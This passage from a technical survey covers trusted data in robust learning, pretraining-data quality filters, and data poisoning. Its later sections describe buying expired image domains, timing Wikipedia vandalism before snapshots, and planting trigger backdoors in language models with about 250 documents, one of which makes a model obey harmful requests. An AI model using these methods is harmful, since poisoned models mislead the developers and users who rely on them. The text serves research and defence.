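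Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether a larger reference would make filtering unnecessary. They filtered web text against a small reference, kept the top 20%, and treated the result as a new reference large enough to train on. A model trained directly on it had an accuracy of 50.1%. When they filtered the web again using the new reference, a model trained on the top 1% reached 53.8%. Since the new reference was itself filtered web text, the result mainly shows that a second, stricter pass helped, not that filtered web text would beat an equally large collection of human-curated text.

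They also propose a test of whether a score measures quality. If one dataset is better than another, training on it should give a lower loss than training on the worse one, even on test pages from the worse one. This mostly held when they lowered quality by scrambling the words of some pages, but not for the filter's scores, which they think come closer to measuring similarity in style or subject.

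### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Strict filters have become a problem for developers who train on 15 or 20 trillion tokens and don't want to repeat pages many times. *Nemotron-CC* reports that the *DataComp-LM* and FineWeb-Edu filters each find only about 10% of the high-quality tokens in Common Crawl. It combines three classifiers with different preferences, so that a page one undervalues can still get a high score from another.

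The report on NVIDIA's *Nemotron-H* (2025) models describes the resulting dataset, which has 6.3 trillion English tokens in five quality classes. Training on a high-quality subset gave an MMLU score 5.6 points higher than training on the *DataComp-LM* dataset. Training on all five classes gave about the same accuracy as training on *DataComp-LM*, but the full set has four times as many unique tokens.

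*MiniCPM4* (2025), which presents a family of small models, changes how the reference is chosen. It trains on candidate examples and keeps those that clearly improve the model. It also reports that fastText remains popular because it needs less compute. To filter 15 trillion tokens, a classifier built on a language model needs about 6,000 hours of GPU time, while fastText takes under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 ordinary processors.

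If the aim is a high benchmark score, the benchmark can be the reference. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. Comparing every page with every question would take too much compute, so the method ranks a sample of 10 million pages this way and trains a classifier to predict the ranking of the rest. Even the top-ranked pages were only moderately similar to any question, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

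*OPUS* (2026) chooses text during training. It first collects the 30 million tokens of pretraining text most similar to a benchmark. At each training step, it favours examples whose effect on the model agrees with the gradient on this collection, much as Ren and colleagues reweighted examples using trusted photos. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) instead compares texts by the neurons they activate most strongly in a language model, and keeps pages that activate the same neurons as the target examples.

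A benchmark is a narrower reference than an encyclopedia, and a gain on it may overstate the general improvement. The losses that Xie and colleagues measured with mismatched references show how much worse a model can perform when its actual use differs from the target.

### Dialects and smaller languages

A filter treats any kind of writing that is rare in the reference as low quality. The 2024 survey cites a replication of GPT-3's filter by Gururangan and colleagues, who found that its apparently neutral scores reflected a judgment about whose writing is worth keeping. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in open training corpora. Filters may not be the only cause, since the dialect may also be rare in the crawl. But earlier research showed that a list of blocked words used to clean one popular corpus disproportionately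 removed text in this dialect.

Many other languages have little curated text to serve as a reference. To test filters that work across languages, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trains a one-billion-parameter model on the text each filter selects. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) converts an English filter into one for more than 100 languages. Models trained on the text it selected matched those trained with existing multilingual filters, and did no worse on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. The converted filter also applied the English criteria to languages missing from its training data. Because the method spreads the English filter's standards to other languages, the tests of cultural knowledge are an important check for harm.

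### From mostly bad to mostly good

Suppose 10% of web pages are good, and a filter keeps 80% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones. Of every 1,000 pages, it keeps 80 good and 18 bad, so the new dataset is 82% good. In general, if the filter keeps a fraction t of good pages and u of bad ones, it multiplies the ratio of good to bad pages by t/u. Here the ratio rises by a factor of 40, from 1:9 to 40:9.

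This lets the learner use ordinary robust methods for a corrupted minority, because only 18% of the data are now bad. When 90% were bad, no method could give a single reliable answer without trusted data.

The fewer good pages there are to begin with, however, the more accurate the filter has to be. If only 1% of pages are good, the same filter produces a set that is 29% good. Running it again would not help, because every page would get the same score. A second filter whose mistakes were independent of the first's would raise the share to 94%, although filters that use similar features tend to make similar mistakes. A filter with low recall also has to reject more of the bad pages. At α = 0.1, one that finds only 10% of good pages has to let through fewer than 1.1% of the bad ones to leave a good majority.

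The good pages that survive are also no longer a representative sample, because the fifth that the filter removed was not chosen at random. If some property of the good pages has standard deviation σ, losing a fifth of them can shift its average by up to 0.5σ. This resembles strong contamination, except that the filter, rather than an adversary, removes the clean points.

### How far the comparison with the formal model goes

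The calculation assumes that the bad pages don't adapt to the filter. In the example, good pages are no longer the majority once the filter lets through more than 8.9% of the bad ones. If the writers of bad pages imitated the reference so well that 80% got through, the filtered set would be only 10% good, the same as before filtering. The theorems of Charikar and colleagues hold for any bad points, provided the adversary doesn't know the trusted ones. No comparable theorem covers a web filter. Wikipedia and several of the classifiers are public, so a writer can test a page against them before publishing it.

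A page can resemble the reference corpus without being accurate or harmless. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their average scores on all three filters tested. DSIR's features have a similar limitation because "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" differ in only one word and three word pairs, which would barely change the weight of a long page. These filters were built to find text that makes models more capable, and a well-written page with a hostile purpose may pass easily.

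Filters also score each page separately, whereas the robust algorithms look for patterns across the whole dataset. Zhao and Wan's method, for example, would detect thousands of gradients shifted in the same direction. If 50,000 well-written pages all made the same false claim about a company, each in different words, a filter might score every page accurately, and only comparing the pages would reveal the campaign. Deduplication removes near-copies but would miss most of these pages. Scoring whole websites, as in the methods that weight data by source, would help only if the pages came from a few sites.

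The reference differs from a trusted dataset in another way. In the formal model, the trusted points are few, but they come from the distribution of interest. A reference corpus can have billions of tokens and still come from the wrong distribution, since people want language models to write code and hold conversations as well as produce encyclopedia articles. More trusted points reduce random error, but a larger Wikipedia would not correct this mismatch. (An attacker might also edit the reference itself, which the formal model rules out.)

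Web filters therefore lack the kind of guarantee that the earlier methods have, and the case for them is that they improve benchmark scores. Those benchmarks test knowledge and skill, so they are poor evidence of how well a filter handles planted text.

### Training with an imperfect judge

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) provides some theory for filters that make mistakes. It analyses a classifier trained on examples that an oracle selects, keeping only those that it considers correctly labelled and that pass a difficulty test. The paper derives a formula for the classifier's test error in the limit of large datasets. The error depends on the share of examples kept and on how closely their labels follow the rule that produced the original labels and the oracle's own rule.

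A simple case shows why the oracle's rule matters. Suppose data points are spread evenly in every direction around the origin, and each point's correct label depends on which side of a plane through the origin it lies. If the oracle uses a plane tilted 30° from the correct one, it mislabels 30/180, or one sixth, of the points.

If the original labels are coin flips, the filter keeps only the examples whose labels match the oracle's. A classifier trained on them learns the oracle's plane and misclassifies about one sixth of new points, compared with half for one trained on all the original labels.

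If the original labels are all correct, the oracle rejects the sixth of them that it would mislabel. The remaining labels are all correct, but the two wedges between the planes contain no examples. A linear classifier fitted to the remaining data by least squares lies halfway between the planes, 15° from the correct one, and misclassifies one twelfth of new points. Without the oracle, it would have found the correct plane. More data from the same source would not reduce this error, because the oracle would leave the same gap in it. A web filter that consistently rejects one kind of good page may cause a similar bias, which a larger crawl would not remove.

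## When the trusted set misleads or misses the attack

The guarantees so far assume that the trusted points are clean, that they come from the distribution of interest, and that the adversary hasn't seen them. Each assumption can fail in practice. Even if all three hold, a small sample can easily miss a rare attack.

### An adversary who knows the trusted points

Zhao and Wan give a simple attack that works if the adversary knows the trusted average. The adversary takes a clean dataset and reflects a random half of the points across that average. If the true mean is 3 and the trusted average is 5, a point at 2.8 moves to 7.2. The data then form two equal clusters, around 3 and 7, and the trusted average is exactly halfway between them.

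If the noise is symmetric, as Gaussian noise is, the trusted points are equally probable whichever cluster is real. The untrusted data also look the same either way, so neither dataset helps identify the real cluster.

In the camera example, the average of 14 verified pictures is about 27σ from the true scene, so the mirrored cloud is about 53σ from it. A learner who selects from a list finds two candidates equally far from the trusted average, and picking one at random gives an error of 53σ half the time. The direct estimator uses the trusted average along the line joining the clouds, because the data vary most in that direction, and ends up midway between them with an error of 27σ. No method can guarantee a smaller error, so the untrusted pictures no longer help. The attack is even easier if only a tenth of the pictures are clean, because the adversary then needs just a ninth of its forgeries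 for the mirrored cloud.

The adversary has to know the trusted points before planting its data. If someone verifies one more picture afterwards, its noise along the line joining the two clouds is only about σ, while the midpoint is 27σ from either centre, so the picture reveals which cloud is real. A learner can therefore defend itself by collecting the untrusted data, preventing any further changes to them, and only then verifying new points. This order suits Zhao and Wan's estimator, which uses the trusted points only in its last step. They also consider it realistic to keep the trusted set secret, since a small clean set can come from a source that the attacker cannot inspect.

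When a web filter uses Wikipedia as its reference, attackers can see the reference, and nobody can check all the billions of new tokens in each crawl. A developer could still check a few hundred of the pages that the filter kept, chosen at random after the crawl was complete. A sample of 300 would give the share of good pages to within about four percentage points. That is enough to detect spammers passing the filter in large numbers, but not to find a few planted pages.

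### Trusted data from a different distribution

Suppose a company wants a spam filter for its customers, whose mail is 30% work and 70% personal. It takes its trusted messages from its employees, whose mail is 90% work. Two candidate filters have the following error rates.

| Messages | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2% | 8% |
| Personal | 20% | 8% |
| Customers' mail | 14.6% | 8% |
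| Trusted set | 3.8% | 8% |

Filter B is better for customers, but on 335 trusted messages from employees, filter A makes about 13 mistakes and B makes about 27, so the company chooses A. More trusted messages from the same employees would only make this wrong choice more certain.

A smaller mismatch would have done no harm. Work mail's true share is 30%, but filter B makes fewer mistakes as long as work mail is less than two thirds of the trusted set. The company could also correct the mismatch by measuring each filter's error separately on work and personal mail, then combining the two rates in the customers' proportions. This correction requires knowing those proportions, and it can't account for a kind of mail that employees never receive.

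A mismatch between the trusted and true distributions loosens the earlier bounds for mean estimation. If their means are a distance b apart, every projection of the trusted average may be off by an extra b, so the error of the selected candidate is at most ε + 2τ + 2b. The bias can be large even when it is hard to see. Suppose someone took the verified pictures in slightly brighter light, which raised every pixel by 0.05σ. Over 10,000 pixels, b is 5σ, and the bound rises by 10σ.

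The direct estimator is usually less sensitive because it uses the trusted data in only a few directions. If these are 81 directions unrelated to the lighting, only about 0.45σ of the bias enters the estimate. But an adversary who knew about the lighting could spread its forgeries along the direction of the lighting bias. The estimator would then rely on the trusted pictures in that direction, and the whole 5σ would enter the estimate.

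In federated learning, a root dataset typed by a company's employees could easily differ from what customers type. Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust remained effective in their tests as long as the root data did not differ too much from the overall training data, but their theorem doesn't cover such a mismatch.

FLTrust can tolerate some bias in the root data partly because of how it uses that data. Suppose the bias tilts the server's update 30° away from the true direction, while all honest updates point the right way. Each honest update gets a trust score of 0.87 instead of 1, but because the scores are equal, the weighted average still points in the right direction. Including the server's own update would tilt the average, and the risk of such bias is one reason Cao and colleagues leave that update out.

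The bias does let attackers send updates further from the true direction without scoring zero. A hostile update at 90° to the true direction would score zero against an unbiased server update. But if it is on the same side as the tilt, it is only 60° from the biased server update and scores 0.5. If 60% of the machines send such updates, the average is about 41° from the true direction.

### Bad examples in the trusted set

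A *backdoor* is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training data and shows only when a rare trigger is present, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Many defences against backdoors and wrong labels need a small set of clean examples, often called a *base set*. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five of these defences with a few bad examples in the base set.

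Frequency Detector is meant to detect poisoned images, and MNTD classifies whole models by whether they learned from poisoned data. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU are meant to remove a backdoor from a trained model. MW-Net (Meta-Weight-Net) is the weighting method mentioned earlier for training on wrong labels. The table's second column gives the result of random guessing for the first two defences and of using no defence for the other three.

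| Defence and measure | Guessing or no defence | Clean base set | Bad examples added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector: poisoned images found | 50% | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.1% |
| MNTD: detection score (AUC) | 50% | 99.9% | 10 in 1,000 | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse: attacks that succeed | 97.4% | 18.8% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU: attacks that succeed | 97.4% | 12.6% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.8% |
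| MW-Net: accuracy | 70.0% | 91.2% | 20 in 100 | 81.8% |

A single poisoned image made Frequency Detector far worse than guessing. I-BAU lost most of its effect when 0.8% of the base set was poisoned. I-BAU adds a suspected trigger to some clean images, keeps their correct labels, and retrains the model to remove the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen class. A poisoned image in the base set reinforces that link. Neural Cleanse adds the trigger to more of the images, which Zeng and colleagues think is why it tolerates more contamination. MW-Net is the least fragile of the five, since it still improved on ordinary training when a fifth of its base labels were wrong.

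Choosing a classifier by its average loss on trusted examples is also fairly tolerant of bad examples. If a fraction γ of the trusted set is bad and losses lie between 0 and 1, each candidate's average loss can move by at most γ, so the chosen classifier's error rate can rise by at most 2γ. That is two percentage points if 1% of the trusted set is bad. Averages are more fragile when the task is to estimate a mean, so a learner who suspects contamination there should use the median-based tournament.

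### Searching for a clean subset

A developer who has only untrusted data might try to build a trusted set by inspecting some of the data. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 experts from three data-labelling companies to try this. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 small images and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different attack for each set. Three experts inspected each set, and no expert saw more than one.

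The experts missed about 8% of the images with only a wrong label and about 11% of those with both a trigger and a wrong label. When an attack altered the image slightly and left the label correct, they missed more than 86%, compared with about 90% if they had marked images at random. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

If an expert misses 11% of the poisoned images, about 1.3% of the images they accept are poisoned, more than the contamination that defeated I-BAU. For the attacks with correct labels, screening only lowers the poisoned share from 10% to about 9.5%. All the images came from CIFAR-10 and were only 32 pixels wide, so experts might do better with larger ones.

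Five automatic methods for finding outliers were no more reliable. Zeng and colleagues used them to choose the 1,000 least suspicious images, but none consistently produced a clean set, and each did worse than random selection against some attacks. Against one attack, a method chose only poisoned images from the class that the attack targeted.

Their own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a way to divide the dataset so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. A model trained on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones, because their labels or features don't fit what it has learned. Trying every division would take far too long, so the method approximates the search:

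1. It trains a model on the whole dataset for one pass, which gives every image the same weight at the start.
2. In a second pass, it trains a small network to assign each image a weight, raising the loss on low-weight images while the model trains mainly on high-weight ones.
3. It repeats both passes several times with different random seeds, and applies each resulting pair of networks to randomly cropped, rotated, flipped or blurred copies of the images.
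4. It averages the weights and keeps the images with the highest ones in each class.

With five repetitions, this took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with about seven hours for the slowest outlier method. In the main tests, which covered four image datasets and up to 12 attacks, the 1,000 images it selected never included a poisoned one. Defences worked about as well with these images as with a base set known to be clean.

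Zeng and colleagues also disguised the poisoned images to make Meta-Sift give them high weights, but the images it chose were still clean. The disguise sometimes ruined the attack, which weakens this evidence. One attack's success rate fell from 100% to 6%. They leave open whether someone could design a disguise that fools Meta-Sift and preserves the attack.

Meta-Sift also works when 40% of the images are poisoned, but it fails at 50%. The images it chose then included, on average, 24% to 63% as many poisoned ones as a random choice would have. At 50%, a model trained on either half does badly on the other, so a high loss no longer shows which half is clean. A learner faces the same obstacle when estimating a mean from mostly bad data. Meta-Sift can therefore supply a trusted set when most of the data are good, but semi-verified learning, where most of the data may be corrupted, needs one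 from another source.

### Altering web datasets and Wikipedia

A reference corpus may be good when its curators compile it but altered by the time it reaches the developer. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines two ways this could happen.

The first affects large image datasets, which often consist of captions and web addresses. Each developer has to download the images, and the owner of an address may have changed since the curators looked at it. Carlini and colleagues studied ten datasets and found that someone could have gained control of at least 0.01% of the images in each for no more than $60 a year. They also bought a few abandoned addresses, served no altered images, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have affected.

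They also simulated an attack on their own copy of one of these datasets, LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They searched two datasets for signs of similar attacks and found none.

The second weakness is that vandalism on Wikipedia can end up in the trusted data. Volunteers remove most of it quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep whatever was on a page when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits to estimate that an attacker who timed edits well could alter 6.5% of the documents in an English snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and they note that edit limits and account blocks would reduce the real number. For the other languages they studied, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. This matters for multilingual filters that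 use Wikipedia as their reference, such as the one by Wenzek and colleagues.

Changing a small part of the reference could greatly affect a filter, because the score depends on a ratio. Suppose pages in an attacker's style make up 0.001% of the web and, after the edits, 0.1% of the reference. If the classifier can recognise the style, these pages have a ratio of 100, five times that of the textbook pages in the earlier example. Even a very strict filter would then keep the attacker's web pages.

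For image datasets, Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The developer discards any image whose code doesn't match. Six of the datasets adopted this, and the researchers gave the most popular download program an option to check the codes.

The check also discards many harmless images that websites have resized or compressed again. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original codes. Using codes that stay the same after small changes would keep more images, but attackers can forge images to match them.

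One proposed defense for Wikipedia is to copy the articles in random order, so that attackers can't predict when an edit has to be in place. If the copying took 24 hours, this would protect about 89.5% of articles. A more thorough defense is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Moderators revert an estimated 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would reduce what remains by a factor of five. Neither measure helps much against subtle changes that moderators don't notice, and both work less well for languages with few moderators.

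Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no moderators and no original version known to be clean. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, but they leave the details to later work.

### Attacks too rare for the sample

Suppose the trusted set is secret, representative and perfectly clean, and a model misbehaves only on inputs that contain a trigger. If one input in a million contains it, then 10,000 trusted examples include no trigger 99% of the time. A model that passes all 10,000 tests probably has an error rate below 0.03%, but that limit is 300 times the trigger's frequency. It would take about three million examples to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

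An attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary users never type, and then no random sample of ordinary inputs will reveal it, however large. Hypothesis selection doesn't solve this, because two candidates that are identical except for a backdoor in one get the same score on the trusted examples. If the one with the backdoor is also slightly more accurate on ordinary inputs, it gets selected. This doesn't contradict any of the theorems, because they bound the average loss, and a model that fails on only one input in a million has a very low average loss.

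An attacker may need few documents to plant such a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 were enough. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

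The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received more text, generally 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models, with three random seeds for each combination. To measure the attack, they compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text.

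With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

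Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

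In the largest model's dataset, more than 99.999% of the tokens were clean. By the standards of robust statistics, such data are almost perfect, which is correct for estimating an average. Semi-verified learning addresses data that are mostly bad, but raising the clean fraction even to this level doesn't rule out a backdoor.

A web filter may not stop the attack, but it forces the attacker to publish more pages. If 2% of the attacker's pages get through, the attacker has to publish 12,500 pages to plant 250. If the pages imitate the reference well and 80% get through, about 310 are enough. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, so their experiments don't show what share a real filter would catch. A filter would probably remove pages of gibberish easily.

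The researchers also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. They tested only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones might need more documents. Their largest dataset was less than a fiftieth of the 15 trillion tokens that some developers now use, so the constant number of documents is an extrapolation at that scale.

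Trusted data can still help if the learner uses them for something other than measuring average performance, for example by continuing to train on clean data. When Souly and colleagues did this for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier training, but the researchers could not explain why.

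Defenders can also search for the trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that, when added to clean images, makes the model assign them all to one class. The clean images don't need to contain the trigger, so its rarity no longer matters. With 1,000 clean images of traffic signs, searching for the trigger and then retraining the model reduced the attack's success rate from 97.4% to 18.8%. Finding a trigger phrase in a language model is probably harder, because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can, and the defender has to guess what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

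Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first. Defenders can then inspect the dataset and the trained model, and choose their tests based on what they find.
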